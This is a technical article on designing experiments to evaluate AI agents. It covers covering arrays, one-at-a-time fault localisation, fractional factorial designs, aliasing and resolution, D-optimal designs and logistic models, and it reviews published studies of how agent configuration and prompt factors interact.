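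Noise obscures the smallest effects first. In another test, with 100 factors and 10% noise, Seidel and colleagues found all nine influential factors when the effects were equally large. When each effect was half the size of the one before, they found only five, and raising the separation from one to four revealed only one more. Single runs of an agent are very noisy by this standard. At a success rate of 80%, the standard deviation of one pass/fail result is 40 points, which is larger than the 24-point drop the related distractor causes in the Hindi score. Repeating each row reduces this noise, but the extra runs have to fit the budget.

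Adding terms one at a time can also lead to errors, because one wrong choice affects all later ones. Akhtar, Zhang and colleagues therefore keep the 50 best models at each step and rank terms by how much they improve the fit across all of them. Their method is "level-wise": it attributes effects to particular levels of a factor. This suits failures that occur only at one pair of settings. In their example, two factors have three levels each, and only one of the nine combinations has an effect. The level-wise method needs one term to describe this, while a common way of coding the levels needs nine if that combination is the baseline.

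Akhtar and colleagues tested their method on subsets of runs from old experiments. For a chemical reactor with five factors, the method ranked the same two interactions first with either nine or 11 of the original 32 runs, in agreement with the original analysis. An experiment on rubber production, with 24 factors and 28 runs, was harder because one result was an outlier. Using two 20-run subsets, each with a separation of one, the method correctly identified the dominant factor in the first but ranked an interaction involving that factor first in the second, which included the outlier. With all 28 runs, which had a separation of four, it identified the dominant factor despite the outlier, but here too the design with the higher separation had more runs.

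### Changing one suspect at a time

An evaluator who can run more tests after seeing a failure has a simpler option, which is to change some of the failing test's settings and run it again. *Locating Minimal Fault Interaction in Combinatorial Testing* describes this basic idea. The changed settings are irrelevant if the test still fails, but at least one of them matters if it passes.

For row 9 of the customer-service array, this takes seven runs if results don't vary:

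| Change to row 9 | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi to English | pass | needed for the failure, change back |
| retail to airline | fail | irrelevant |
| related distractor to none | pass | needed for the failure, change back |
| JSON to plain text | fail | irrelevant |
| angry to polite | fail | irrelevant |
| short to long tool descriptions | fail | irrelevant |
| relevant document last to first | fail | irrelevant |

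*Characterizing Failure-Causing Parameter Interactions by Adaptive Testing* (Zhang and Zhang, 2011) shows that a method of this kind needs at most k tests to find one faulty combination among k factors. Changing several settings at once and narrowing down by halves takes at most t(⌈log₂ k⌉ + 1) + 1 tests for a combination of t settings. For a faulty pair, halving lowers the limit from 75 tests to 17 when there are 75 factors, but raises it from seven to nine when there are seven, so a suite with seven factors is too small to benefit.

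Crossing out first saves most of these runs. After rows 9 and 10 fail, only two pairs can explain both failures, and one more run of row 9, with the relevant document placed first, distinguishes them. If that run fails, the related distractor is the cause, and if it passes, the document order is. When only row 16 fails, the evaluator has to change at most four settings, one at a time, which brings the total to at most 20 runs. A locating array would need at least 22. It is more useful when all runs have to be scheduled in advance, or when there are so many factors and failures that following up each failure would take too long.

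The new setting must not cause a failure of its own. If the agent fails on both Hindi and Swahili in banking conversations, switching from one to the other will make the language look irrelevant. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* suggests working step by step from a scenario that works towards the one that fails. Similarly, an evaluator can take the replacement settings from a row that passed, although a mixture of the two rows may still contain an untested combination.

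Noise is a problem here too. Dougherty and colleagues say that nondeterministic environments don't support choosing tests based on earlier results. This is too strict for agents, since an evaluator can repeat each follow-up run, but a single run is not enough. If row 9 fails only 40% of the time, it will pass 60% of the time after an irrelevant change, such as from JSON to plain text, and each pass will wrongly suggest that the prompt format caused the failure. The evaluator should repeat both the original row and the changed one and compare their failure rates.

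## Factorial designs: measuring effects and interactions

A setting that lowers the agent's success rate from 90% to 84% leaves no clear pattern of passes and failures, so the evaluator can't find it by crossing out combinations and has to estimate the size of the drop. Factorial designs do this by running all combinations of the factors' levels, or a chosen part of them, and comparing averages. Ronald Fisher and other statisticians developed such methods in the 1920s to improve farm yields, as Kacker, Kuhn and colleagues (2012) recount in *Combinatorial Testing for Software Used in Metrology*.

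### Effects as coefficients

Give each two-level factor a variable x that is −1 at one level and +1 at the other. For two factors, the usual model of the score y is

y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₁₂x₁x₂ + ε.

β₀ is the overall average, β₁ and β₂ describe the main effects, β₁₂ describes the interaction, and ε is random variation between runs. Here are the signs for the invented success rates from the first section:

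| | Language | Distractor | Language × distractor | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no distractor | − | − | + | 90% |
| English, related distractor | − | + | − | 86% |
| Hindi, no distractor | + | − | − | 84% |
| Hindi, related distractor | + | + | + | 60% |

To estimate an effect, the evaluator multiplies each score by the sign in that effect's column, adds the results and divides by half the number of rows. Statisticians call this sum a contrast. The language effect is (−90 − 86 + 84 + 60)/2 = −16 points, and the distractor effect is −14. The interaction is (90 − 86 − 84 + 60)/2 = −10, half the 20-point difference between the distractor's losses in the two languages. All interactions below use this halved scale.

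Each coefficient is half the corresponding effect, because x rises by two when a factor changes level. The fitted model is therefore y = 80 − 8x₁ − 7x₂ − 5x₁x₂. For Hindi with a related distractor, it gives 80 − 8 − 7 − 5 = 60, which matches the data.

If you multiply any two of the sign columns entry by entry, the products add up to zero. NIST's *Process Improvement*, a handbook chapter for engineers, calls such columns orthogonal. This means that both levels of the distractor have the same mix of languages, so a large effect of language can't distort the estimate for the distractor.

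With more factors, the model has a term for each factor and each pair of factors. Seven two-level factors have seven main effects and 21 two-factor interactions, so the model has 29 coefficients, including the average. A factor with v levels needs v − 1 coefficients for its main effect.

*Multi-Factor Experiments*, a chapter of teaching notes, advises analysts to decide which interactions to include before the analysis. Many analysts instead test for an interaction first and drop it if the test doesn't detect one. Their confidence intervals are then too narrow, because the calculation doesn't account for how slightly different data would have led to a different model.

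### Every run counts for every factor

In a balanced design with N runs, half the runs have a given factor at one level and half at the other. If a single result has variance σ², each half's average has variance 2σ²/N, and the difference between the two averages has variance 4σ²/N. Box and Hunter (1961) give this formula in *The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I*. The variance does not depend on the number of factors. The evaluator uses the same runs to compare English with Hindi and polite with angry users, so adding a factor does not make the other estimates less precise.

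Changing one factor at a time lacks this advantage. With seven two-level factors, it requires eight combinations, the baseline and one for each changed factor, and each comparison uses only two of them. To match the precision of a 16-run factorial design, the evaluator would have to run each combination eight times, for a total of 64 runs. Even then, each estimate would describe the effect only at the baseline, while the factorial estimate averages over many conditions.

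The saving is more valuable when each run involves a person. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* describes a trial of seven components of a treatment. The trial needed 632 participants to detect a small effect of any one component. Seven separate experiments with the same power would have needed about that many each.

### Tasks as blocks, and random order

Tasks usually differ in difficulty, which often changes the score more than a surface factor does, so the design has to keep this difference out of the estimated effects. NIST's rule for such disturbances is "Block what you can, randomize what you cannot." A block is a group of runs that share some condition the experimenter isn't interested in. In NIST's example, engineers compare four dosages of a material in silicon wafers, but results vary from one furnace run to the next. The engineers put one wafer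 of each dosage into every furnace run, so that a hot furnace affects all four dosages equally.

For an agent suite, the task is the natural block. The evaluator runs every row of the design on every task, so each task contributes equally to both sides of every comparison and its difficulty cancels out. With 20 tasks and 16 rows, this takes 320 runs.

With half that budget, the evaluator could divide the tasks into two groups of ten and give each group eight of the rows. Box and Hunter assign the rows by treating the group as one more two-level factor in the design. Every setting then appears equally often in both groups, so a difference in difficulty between the groups doesn't bias the main effects.

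Running the rows within each task in random order guards against changes that the evaluator can't control, such as an unannounced update to the model, by spreading their effect over all the settings.

### Running half the combinations

Suppose the agent's accuracy is 80% everywhere except for Hindi with a related distractor, where it is 60%. The evaluator also wants to vary the prompt format between plain text and JSON, which in truth makes no difference. To avoid running all eight combinations, the evaluator runs four and sets the sign of the format in each row to the product of the other two signs:

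| Language | Distractor | Format = language × distractor | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (−) | none (−) | JSON (+) | 80% |
| Hindi (+) | none (−) | plain text (−) | 80% |
| English (−) | related (+) | plain text (−) | 80% |
| Hindi (+) | related (+) | JSON (+) | 60% |

The two JSON rows average 70% and the two plain-text rows average 80%, so JSON seems to lower the score by 10 points, although it has no effect. The format column is identical to the column for the language × distractor interaction, so the difference between the averages measures the sum of the format effect and the interaction effect, 0 + (−10). The two effects are aliased, which means they can't be separated using these four rows. Repeating each row would only measure the sum more precisely.

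Box and Hunter give a quick way to list all the aliases in a fraction. Write L, D and F for the three columns and I for a column of plus signs. The evaluator chose F = LD. Any column multiplied by itself gives I, so multiplying both sides by F gives I = LDF, which is called the defining relation. The "word" LDF is the design's generator. Multiplying the defining relation by any effect gives that effect's alias:

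- L = DF
- D = LF
- F = LD

The estimated effect of language, −10 points, is correct in this example only because the distractor and the format don't interact.

The four combinations that the evaluator left out have F = −LD. In those rows, the contrast for format measures its effect minus the interaction, so JSON seems to add 10 points. Averaging the estimates from the two fractions gives the true effect, zero, and half the difference, first minus second, gives the interaction, −10. Running a second fraction can therefore separate a main effect from an interaction that the first fraction combined.

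The doubt is often unimportant. In a four-factor example from Box and Hunter, one factor has an estimated effect of 5.4 in one half of the combinations and 5.8 in the other. Across all the combinations, its main effect is 5.6, and the three-factor interaction aliased with it is only −0.2.

The 16-row covering array for the customer-service suite has the same weakness as the four-row fraction. The array is balanced enough to estimate all the main effects, since each factor's levels appear in the same proportions at every level of every other factor. (Filling the free positions differently from row to row would lose this balance.) But rows 9 and 10, the only ones with Hindi and a related distractor, both place the relevant document last. If accuracy is 60% in those two rows and 80% in the rest, the eight rows with the document last average 75% and the other eight average 80%. Placing the document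 last then appears to lower accuracy by 5 points, although the drop comes from the combination of Hindi and a related distractor.

### Resolution

The resolution of a fraction is the length of the shortest word in its defining relation. A higher resolution means less harmful aliasing:

- **Resolution III:** main effects are aliased with two-factor interactions, but not with each other. The four-row fraction is an example.
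- **Resolution IV:** main effects are clear of two-factor interactions, but some two-factor interactions are aliased with each other.
- **Resolution V:** main effects and two-factor interactions are all clear of each other, but some two-factor interactions are aliased with three-factor ones.

In general, a design of resolution R never aliases an effect of p factors with an effect of fewer than R − p factors. *A systematic assessment of Large Language Models* (Vazquez, Rother and Charles-Gonzalez, 2025) calculates resolution as the strength of the orthogonal array plus one. A resolution IV design therefore has strength three, so it also covers every triple of settings.

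The table compares designs for seven factors with two levels each. The resolutions come from *Available 2 level factorial designs*, part of the documentation for the statistics program Minitab.

| Design | Rows | What the evaluator can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise covering array | 6 | no effects separately, but every pair appears |
| Resolution III | 8 | main effects, if no factors interact |
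| Resolution IV | 16 | main effects, if no three factors interact |
| Resolution VII | 64 | main effects and all two-factor interactions |
| Full factorial | 128 | everything |

The number of rows jumps from 16 to 64 because no 32-row fraction of seven factors built from generators reaches resolution V, even though 32 rows are more than enough for the 29 coefficients. Such a fraction needs two generators, and its defining relation contains three words: the two generators and their product. Each factor appears in exactly two of these words or in none, so the three words have at most 14 letters in total. Resolution V requires at least five letters in each word, or 15 in total. Designs without generators can estimate the 29 coefficients from as few as 29 rows, but the estimates are correlated.

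Vazquez and colleagues print a 16-row design of resolution IV for seven factors. Textbook tables, such as *Tables of 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs*, list suitable generators for other sizes. To use the 16-row design for a two-level version of the customer-service suite, the evaluator runs all 16 combinations of language, service type, distractor and format, and sets the other three factors by multiplying signs:

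- user tone = language × service type × distractor
- tool-description length = language × service type × format
- document order = language × distractor × format

The 21 two-factor interactions then fall into seven groups of three. For example, language × distractor is aliased with service type × tone and with format × document order. If the contrast for this group is −10, the evaluator knows that at least one of these interactions matters. The evaluator needs outside knowledge or more runs to attribute the effect to language × distractor.

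An evaluator can also start with the eight-row design of resolution III and decide afterwards which eight rows to add. Box and Hunter show two ways to choose them, both of which repeat the original rows with some or all signs reversed. Reversing every sign makes all the main effects clear of two-factor interactions. Reversing only one factor's signs, such as those for language, makes that factor's main effect and its six two-factor interactions clear of all the other main effects and two-factor interactions. The second method suits a company that mainly wants to know what changes when its customers write in Hindi.

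### Two fractions from AI research

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, used a resolution IV design. They tested four additions to a coding agent that writes input files for a physics simulator:

- a search tool for the documentation
- a check that stops the agent from finishing with an invalid file
- a version of that check that the agent can call while it works
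- a short cheat sheet

The experiment used eight of the 16 combinations (those with none, two or all four of the additions), each run three times on 17 tasks. The score measures similarity to a correct file, from 0 to 1. The four combinations with the search tool averaged 0.880 and the four without it averaged 0.917, so its main effect was −0.037. The other three main effects came from the same eight averages.

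Ho and colleagues chose a factorial design because removing one addition at a time can't show whether two of them help only together. Their fractional design solves this only in part, because it aliases the interaction between the search tool and the final check with the interaction between the callable check and the cheat sheet. The shared contrast, calculated from their averages, is −0.010, and either pair could be responsible for it.

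They also ran a ninth combination, with everything except the search tool, which tests how well the main effects alone predict a score. The predicted score was 0.923 and the actual score was 0.911. The difference is smaller than the standard deviation between repeated runs, which was 0.018.

*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) used a resolution V design to compare five changes to the training and structure of a small language model, labelled G, M, S, E and H, each either on or off. Sengupta trained the 16 versions with an odd number of changes on, so the defining relation is I = GMSEH. The interaction GM, for example, is aliased only with the three-factor interaction SEH.

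The 16 rows are just enough to estimate the average, five main effects and ten two-factor interactions. No rows are left to estimate noise, so Sengupta trained every version a second time with a different random seed. The selection also omits the version with all five changes off, the natural baseline. The other half of the combinations, with I = −GMSEH, has the same resolution and includes the baseline.

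### More levels, and combinations that can't occur

Two-level fractions don't fit the full customer-service suite, which has factors with three and four levels. Sixteen rows cover all its pairs, but estimating all the main effects and two-factor interactions takes at least 84 rows, because the model has 84 coefficients: one for the average, 13 for main effects and 70 for interactions. The 70 interaction coefficients correspond to the 70 pairs that the evaluator misses by changing one factor at a time. An orthogonal array of strength two would need at least 144 rows, and its strength alone would not guarantee that main effects could be estimated separately from interactions.

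A computer can instead search for a good design of any size. Let X be a table with one row for each run and one column for each coefficient in the model. The variances and covariances of the estimated coefficients are the entries of σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. A D-optimal design has the largest possible determinant of XᵀX, which makes the region of plausible values for all the coefficients together as small as possible. The search typically works as follows:

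1. List all the allowed combinations.
2. Pick a set of rows of the required size at random.
3. Replace a row with another allowed combination if this raises the determinant.
4. Stop when no replacement helps, then repeat from other random sets and keep the best result.

With two factors at two levels each, four runs, and a model with only the average and the main effects, running each combination once gives a determinant of 64. Running the baseline twice and changing each factor once gives 32, so running all four combinations is better.

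NCSS's *D-Optimal Designs*, part of another statistics program's documentation, recommends the method when factors have different numbers of levels. *Emotional expression in music* used it to choose from 14,400 combinations of seven musical cues, so that each level and each pair of levels appeared about equally often.

Forbidden combinations are easy to handle because the evaluator leaves them off the list. If the company doesn't offer banking in Swahili, 72 of the 1,152 combinations disappear. The evaluator also has to drop one of the nine coefficients for the interaction between language and service type, because the remaining 15 pairs can't determine all nine. This leaves 83 coefficients in the model. In a simulation, Montgomery, Loredo and colleagues (*Experimental designs for constrained regions*, 2002) found that D-optimal designs performed very well under such constraints.

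An evaluator rarely needs all 70 interaction coefficients. Box and Hunter distinguish "major" variables, whose interactions matter, from "minor" ones, which probably have at most a main effect. If language, service type and distractor are the major factors in the suite, their three pairwise interactions require 9 + 6 + 6 = 21 coefficients, and the whole model has 35.

A D-optimal design is specific to its model, as MathWorks' *D-Optimal Designs* points out. The search doesn't protect against an interaction that the evaluator left out of the model. Such an interaction may slightly distort several coefficients instead of completely distorting one, which makes it harder to notice. SAS's *The OPTEX Procedure* cites a Bayesian variant by DuMouchel and Jones that depends less on the assumed model.

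### Sparsity and hierarchy

Interpreting a fractional design relies on two assumptions. Sparsity means that only a few effects are large. Hierarchy means that main effects tend to be larger than two-factor interactions, which tend to be larger than interactions of three or more factors. *A randomised fractional factorial screening experiment*, for instance, tested 32 of the 64 combinations of six changes to feedback reports and assumed that interactions of four or more factors were negligible. Any real four-factor interaction would therefore appear as a two-factor interaction.

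Box and Hunter justify hierarchy by smoothness and similarity. If a factor is a quantity, such as the length of a tool description, small changes in it should have small effects. If it is a choice between types, the types should behave alike in some respects. Two paraphrases of an instruction probably meet this condition, but English and Hindi versions may not. Box and Hunter treat the assumption as provisional and recommend checking it as results come in.

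Small designs are informative when only a few factors matter. A resolution III design contains every combination of any two factors equally often, so it works as a full factorial design if only two factors matter. Box and Hunter mention a 32-run design for 16 factors that contains a full factorial design for any three of them.

A fault confined to one combination violates hierarchy because it produces interactions as large as its main effects. The 20-point drop for Hindi with a related distractor produces two main effects and an interaction of −10 points each. If the drop occurs only when the prompt is also in JSON, the three main effects, the three two-factor interactions and the three-factor interaction are all −5 points. In general, a drop of d points confined to one combination of t two-level factors produces 2ᵗ − 1 effects, each d/2ᵗ⁻¹ points in size. In the 16-row design of resolution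 IV, document order is aliased with language × distractor × format, so document order would appear to cause a 5-point drop even if it had no effect. Resolution IV would not prevent this error.

Assuming sparsity can also distort the estimate of noise. The lecture *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) describes a chemical experiment with four factors and eight rows. The analyst can either estimate three aliased pairs of interactions and have no measure of noise, or assume there are no interactions and use those three estimates to measure noise.

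Sengupta first used a related method, which assumes that most effects are zero and estimates noise from the spread of all of them. The resulting standard deviation for a single training run was about six times the one later measured from repeated runs, because many of the effects were real and the method counted them as noise. Only three of the five changes had a clear effect by this first estimate, but a fourth change and several interactions did too when the noise was estimated from repeated runs. A few repeated runs are therefore worth having even when the budget is tight.

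### Points or log-odds

Whether two factors interact can depend on the scale used to measure success. Suppose a related distractor lowers the success rate from 90% to 80% in English and from 60% to 40% in Hindi. The drop in percentage points is twice as large in Hindi, so the factors interact on that scale. The odds, meaning the success rate divided by the failure rate, fall from 9 to 4 in English and from 1.5 to 0.67 in Hindi, a factor of 2.25 in both cases. The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, therefore falls by 0.81 in both languages, so the factors do not interact on the log-odds scale.

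Two drops of the same number of percentage points can also differ in log-odds. Falling from 95% to 90% divides the odds by 2.1, while falling from 55% to 50% divides them by 1.2.

Some interactions remain after the change to log-odds. In the original two-by-two table, the distractor lowers the log-odds by 0.38 in English and 1.25 in Hindi. Without an interaction in log-odds, the success rate for Hindi with a related distractor would be 78% instead of the actual 60%. If an effect changes direction, the interaction remains on any scale that preserves the order of the scores. In Chen's experiments, for example, one agent stalled more often with Chinese-speaking customers on retail tasks but less often on airline tasks.

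A logistic model has the same terms as the model for points, but they add up to the log-odds of success:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₁₂x₁x₂.

A logistic model is the better choice when each run either passes or fails and some success rates are close to 0% or 100%. A model in percentage points can then predict rates above 100%. The usual analysis in points also assumes that all results are equally noisy, but a single pass/fail result has a standard deviation of 30 points at a success rate of 90% and 49 points at 60%. If all the rates lie between about 20% and 80%, the two models usually lead to similar conclusions, and points are easier to explain. A company that wants to know how many more conversations will fail needs an answer in points, but it can calculate one from the logistic model's predicted rates.

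The evaluator should fit the logistic model to individual runs and include a term for each task. Suppose a distractor lowers the success rate on an easy task from 90% to 80% and on a hard one from 10% to 4.7%, dividing the odds by 2.25 in both cases. The average success rate falls from 50% to 42%, which divides the odds by only 1.36. Fitting the model to these averages would therefore underestimate the effect on each task.

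Combinations on which the agent always succeeds cause another problem, because their log-odds are infinite. The software may then report an enormous coefficient and margin of error. More runs or a method that pulls extreme coefficients towards zero may help.

### When additive models don't help

In the 1980s, according to Kacker and colleagues, software testers began using orthogonal arrays from statistics as templates for test suites. But often no array existed for the numbers of levels their parameters had, and the arrays included impossible pairs of values, such as Internet Explorer on Linux.

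In *Factor-Covering Designs for Testing Software*, Dalal and Mallows (1998) raise the more basic objection that choosing a test suite only superficially resembles designing an experiment to estimate main effects and interactions. They write that "Additive models are unhelpful" for software, as are the classical criteria for choosing a design.

Dalal gives reasons for this view in *Challenges in the Information Sciences for Statisticians*. Repeating a deterministic test is wasteful, and an engineer can examine each failure to find its cause. Testers want to know whether the program works under all relevant conditions, so they should judge a suite by how much it covers. By that measure, balance adds rows without any benefit. For 126 two-level factors, an orthogonal array needs at least 128 rows, while a covering array needs ten.

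A small example supports the objection. Suppose a program always fails when the pressure is low and the volume is high, and always works otherwise. The four success rates are 100%, 100%, 100% and 0%, so both main effects and the interaction are −50 points. Low pressure reduces the success rate by 50 points on average, but the reduction is 0 points at low volume and 100 points at high volume, so an engineer would learn more from the one failing test than from the average.

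The argument applies to the ordinary code around a model, such as the tools it calls and the program that grades its answers. It also applies reasonably well to a regression suite in which the agent passes almost everything and the few failing combinations fail nearly every time.

It does not apply when the agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails under the same conditions, because repeating a run then gives new information. Additive models are also useful when many settings each make a task slightly harder. If their effects add up in log-odds, the average and 13 main-effect coefficients describe all 1,152 combinations of the customer-service suite. A list of failing tests would not show this pattern.

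A company can find out which case it faces by running several rows of its covering array ten times each on the same task. If nearly every row always passes or always fails, coverage is the right criterion. If many rows have mixed results, such as four or seven passes out of ten, the company needs a model of the success rate.

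## How factors interact in language models and agents

For the customer-service suite, a model of the success rate with main effects and pairwise interactions has 84 coefficients, while a model that describes every combination separately has 1,152. The smaller model is good enough only if interactions of three or more factors are small. The rule that one or two conditions cause most software failures may not hold for trained networks, so evidence about the size of these interactions has to come from experiments that ran AI systems under many combinations.

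Most of these experiments varied the agent's configuration, such as its tools or time limit, and kept the tasks the same, so they are only indirect evidence about surface factors. The two are similar in some cases, though, since a planning instruction in the configuration and a distractor in the task are both text that the model has to take into account.

### Information, time and model size

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave a coding agent four scientific tasks, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies (which indicates their distance) from images. For each task, the agent's computer held a published specialist model, which the agent had to find and write code to run. The researchers varied five parts of the agent's configuration:

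| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Information | none, name of the specialist model, how to call it, full recipe |
| Reasoning | none, discarded after each step, kept |
| Request to verify the answer | none, ask, require evidence, forbid submitting without it |
| Time limit | 5, 10 or 20 minutes |
| Language model | Qwen3.5 in three sizes |

This makes 432 combinations. Running each one five times on every task took 8,640 runs. On three of the tasks, the specialist model beats the language model working alone, and the score is the share of that gap the agent closes.

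Information had the largest main effect on all three tasks. The difference between its best and worst levels was 1.5 to 1.9 times the standard deviation between repeated runs. The difference for the time limit was 0.1 to 0.3 times that standard deviation.

Time had a small overall effect because more of it helped some agents and hurt others. Raising the limit from 5 to 20 minutes lowered the small model's average score by 0.07 and raised the large model's by 0.03. The effect also depended on how much information the agents had. On the redshift task, agents with no information did worse with more time, those that knew how to call the specialist model did better, and those with the full recipe matched the specialist every time. Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that extra time helps only if the agent has enough information or a capable enough model to use it. Otherwise, the agent may continue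 with a bad approach.

The change of sign comes partly from the score, which includes only runs that finished. More time lets more weak runs finish, which can lower the average even if no run gets worse. Among configurations with at least three finished runs at every time limit, the small model scored 0.81 with 5 minutes and 0.82 with 20. An evaluator who counted unfinished runs as failures could find that extra time helps every model.

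Some of the pairwise interactions were large. On the RNA-folding prediction task, the interaction between information and model explained 13% of the variance that other terms left unexplained, about as much as the main effect of the model. But Wiedmann and colleagues fitted no interactions of three or more factors. Their explanation implies a three-way interaction, because if either good information or a capable model is enough to make time useful, then the interaction between time and information depends on the model. They could test this with their full factorial design, which includes repeated runs.

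The order of the main effects also depended on the model. When Wiedmann and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit had the largest effect on all three tasks, ahead of information.

On the fourth task, a set of astronomy questions, all the configurations failed in the same way. The language model alone answered 97% correctly and the specialist model only 67%, so the agent should have ignored the specialist. Instead, it used the specialist in 99.8% of runs and averaged 69%. Main effects and interactions describe differences between configurations, so even perfect estimates of them would not reveal a mistake that every configuration makes.

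### When one factor explains most of the variance

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, also varied the agent's configuration, switching five components on or off: planning, search tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection (an instruction to assess each step). The agent, based on Llama 3.1 8B, answered 100 questions that each require facts from several documents. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the words of the answer match those of the correct answer.

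A model with only main effects explained 92% of the variance among the 32 average scores. Adding all ten pairwise interactions raised this to 94%. Liu then left out each combination in turn, fitted both models to the other 31 and predicted the missing score. Here the main-effects model explained 87% of the variance, while the model with interactions explained only 75% because its extra coefficients had fitted noise. Liu concludes that the components' effects are mostly additive.

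The scores in Liu's appendix suggest a less general explanation. Combinations with the search tools average 0.204, compared with 0.043 for those without them, and this difference accounts for 86% of the variance in scores. The tools include the command for submitting an answer, so agents without them were bound to do badly. Among the 16 combinations with the tools, the main effects of the other four components explain only 37% of the variance, and the interaction between structured reasoning and reflection explains another 26%. On average, adding reflection lowers the score by 0.03 in agents without structured reasoning and raises it by 0.05 in agents with it.

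The interaction may be noise, because each of the 32 scores comes from a single pass through the questions. When Liu repeated some combinations with ten random seeds, the scores for each combination typically had a standard deviation of about 0.04, as large as the spread among the 16 combinations with tools. The agent with every component except memory scored 0.254 in the original experiment but averaged 0.170 over the ten seeds. The 32 scores therefore show that the tools matter, but provide little evidence about how the other components combine.

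Other results in the paper do point to interactions. Adding reflection to the tools lowered the 8B model's score by 0.07 but raised the 70B model's score by 0.07. On a set of school mathematics problems, the 8B agent got 42% right with every component except planning and 24% with all five. Adding planning lowered the score by 18 points in that case, compared with an average of about 6 points across all subsets of components.

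Liu also cites a contrary result. Lauziere and colleagues modeled the effects of prompt components on arithmetic using main effects and pairwise interactions, and the model explained only 72% to 77% of the variance. The rest could come from interactions among three or more components, noise, or both.

### A "three-way" interaction made of pairs

The prompt is closer to the surface factors of an evaluation suite. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, varied three features of the prompt for 164 programming problems:

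- **Format:** no requirement, JSON or XML.
- **Persona:** none, a developer, or a senior developer with 15 years of experience.
- **Urgency:** none, a moderate appeal to take care, or an emergency that threatens someone's job.

They ran all 27 combinations once per problem on five OpenAI models. For each of the eight combinations of a format, a persona and an urgent message, they calculated what they call the three-way interaction:

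I = Y(f,p,u) − [Y₀ + (Y(f) − Y₀) + (Y(p) − Y₀) + (Y(u) − Y₀)].

Y₀ is the success rate with no constraints, and Y(f) is the rate with only the format constraint. The bracketed term is the rate predicted by adding up the three separate changes. For GPT-4o mini, I was negative in all eight cases and averaged −7.6 points. The largest shortfall was 12.2 points, for JSON with the senior developer and moderate urgency.

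This quantity contains more than a three-way interaction. If JSON and urgency interfere with each other whatever the persona, I will be negative even though only two factors interact. To isolate the three-way part, the evaluator also needs the scores for two constraints at a time:

Y(f,p,u) − Y(f,p) − Y(f,u) − Y(p,u) + Y(f) + Y(p) + Y(u) − Y₀.

The average score for each pair of factors can be calculated from the averages that Jadhav and colleagues publish, although they don't list every two-constraint score. For GPT-4o mini, the nine prompts without a persona average 79.5%. Removing the five known scores leaves an average of 79.0% for the four prompts that combine a format with urgency. Adding the separate effects of format and urgency predicts 89.0% for these four, so the interaction between the two averages −10.0 points. The same calculation gives +1.3 for format and persona and +1.0 for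 persona and urgency. These three interactions add up to the reported −7.6, apart from rounding, so the true three-way interaction averages close to zero. For GPT-4o, the pairwise interactions add up to −5.4 points and the three-way interaction averages about +1.2.

These averages could conceal three-way interactions that cancel out. Still, the experiment is better evidence for pairwise interactions than for larger ones.

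It is also weak evidence that combining constraints does harm. With JSON, the senior developer and moderate urgency together, GPT-4o mini solved 73.2% of the problems, almost the same as the 73.8% it solved with no constraints. The shortfall of 12.2 points arises because JSON and moderate urgency each raised the score alone but the combination did not. The average across all eight triple combinations was 78.4%, higher than with no constraints.

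Errors in the unconstrained score, Y₀, make these results less certain. Y₀ enters I twice, so if the model happened to score two points too low without constraints, all eight values of I would be four points too low. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among eight independent measurements would be.

Jadhav and colleagues left o3-mini, a reasoning model, out of this analysis because its starting score was too low for the calculation to be useful. It solved only 59.8% of problems with no constraints, and each factor alone raised this by 20 to 30 points, so adding three such gains predicts a success rate of well over 100%. GPT-4.1 and its mini version, which started at almost 90%, had average values of I slightly above zero.

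### Gains that don't add up in retrieval pipelines

A retrieval pipeline searches a collection of documents and passes the best matches to a language model, which writes an answer. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) varied eight parts of such a pipeline, with 30,720 possible combinations. Its planned D-optimal design had 242 rows, just enough to estimate the 232 coefficients of a statistical model with all main effects and pairwise interactions.

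Levy and colleagues ran only 167 of these rows, because they dropped 63 that used an expensive way of indexing documents and another 12 failed. Even without that indexing method, the model has 212 coefficients, too many to estimate from 167 rows, so they examined the pairs one at a time. The remaining design is also unbalanced, with between one and seven rows per cell, so part of an apparent interaction may come from other factors.

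With that caveat, some interactions looked about as important as main effects. The embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that a program can compare meanings, had the largest main effect on the quality of the search results, explaining 16% of the variance. Its interaction with reranking, a second step that reorders the results, explained 11%, and reranking's main effect explained 9%.

Before the experiment, Levy and colleagues predicted that pairwise interactions would explain at least 20% of the variance in faithfulness, the extent to which the retrieved documents support the answer. They report that the data did not confirm this. The interactions' estimated share was 4% when they analysed individual answers and 43% when they analysed averages. In both analyses, a model with only main effects scored better on a criterion that penalises extra coefficients.

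In the best-known result from Levy and colleagues, a pipeline containing three techniques raised the search score by only 17%, although their separate gains implied a combined gain of 47%. They suggest that the techniques partly do the same work. Overlap can't be the whole explanation, because reranking alone raised the score by 20%, more than the whole pipeline did. The pipeline also contained other components, including a loop that checks answers, and adding such a loop on its own lowered the score. The comparison shows that separate gains are a poor guide to a full pipeline's performance, but it doesn't measure the interaction between the three techniques.

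Whether two factors interact can also depend on the outcome. Butler and Butler (2026), in *Legal RAG Bench*, combined three embedding models with two language models and asked 100 questions about criminal law. Their company, Isaacus, sells one of the embedding models, Kanon 2. Each cell gives the share of correct answers, followed by the share that the retrieved passages supported:

| Embedding model | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
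|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder | 95%, 95% | 93%, 97% |
| Text Embedding 3 Large | 77%, 96% | 76%, 87% |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | 75%, 92% | 73%, 82% |

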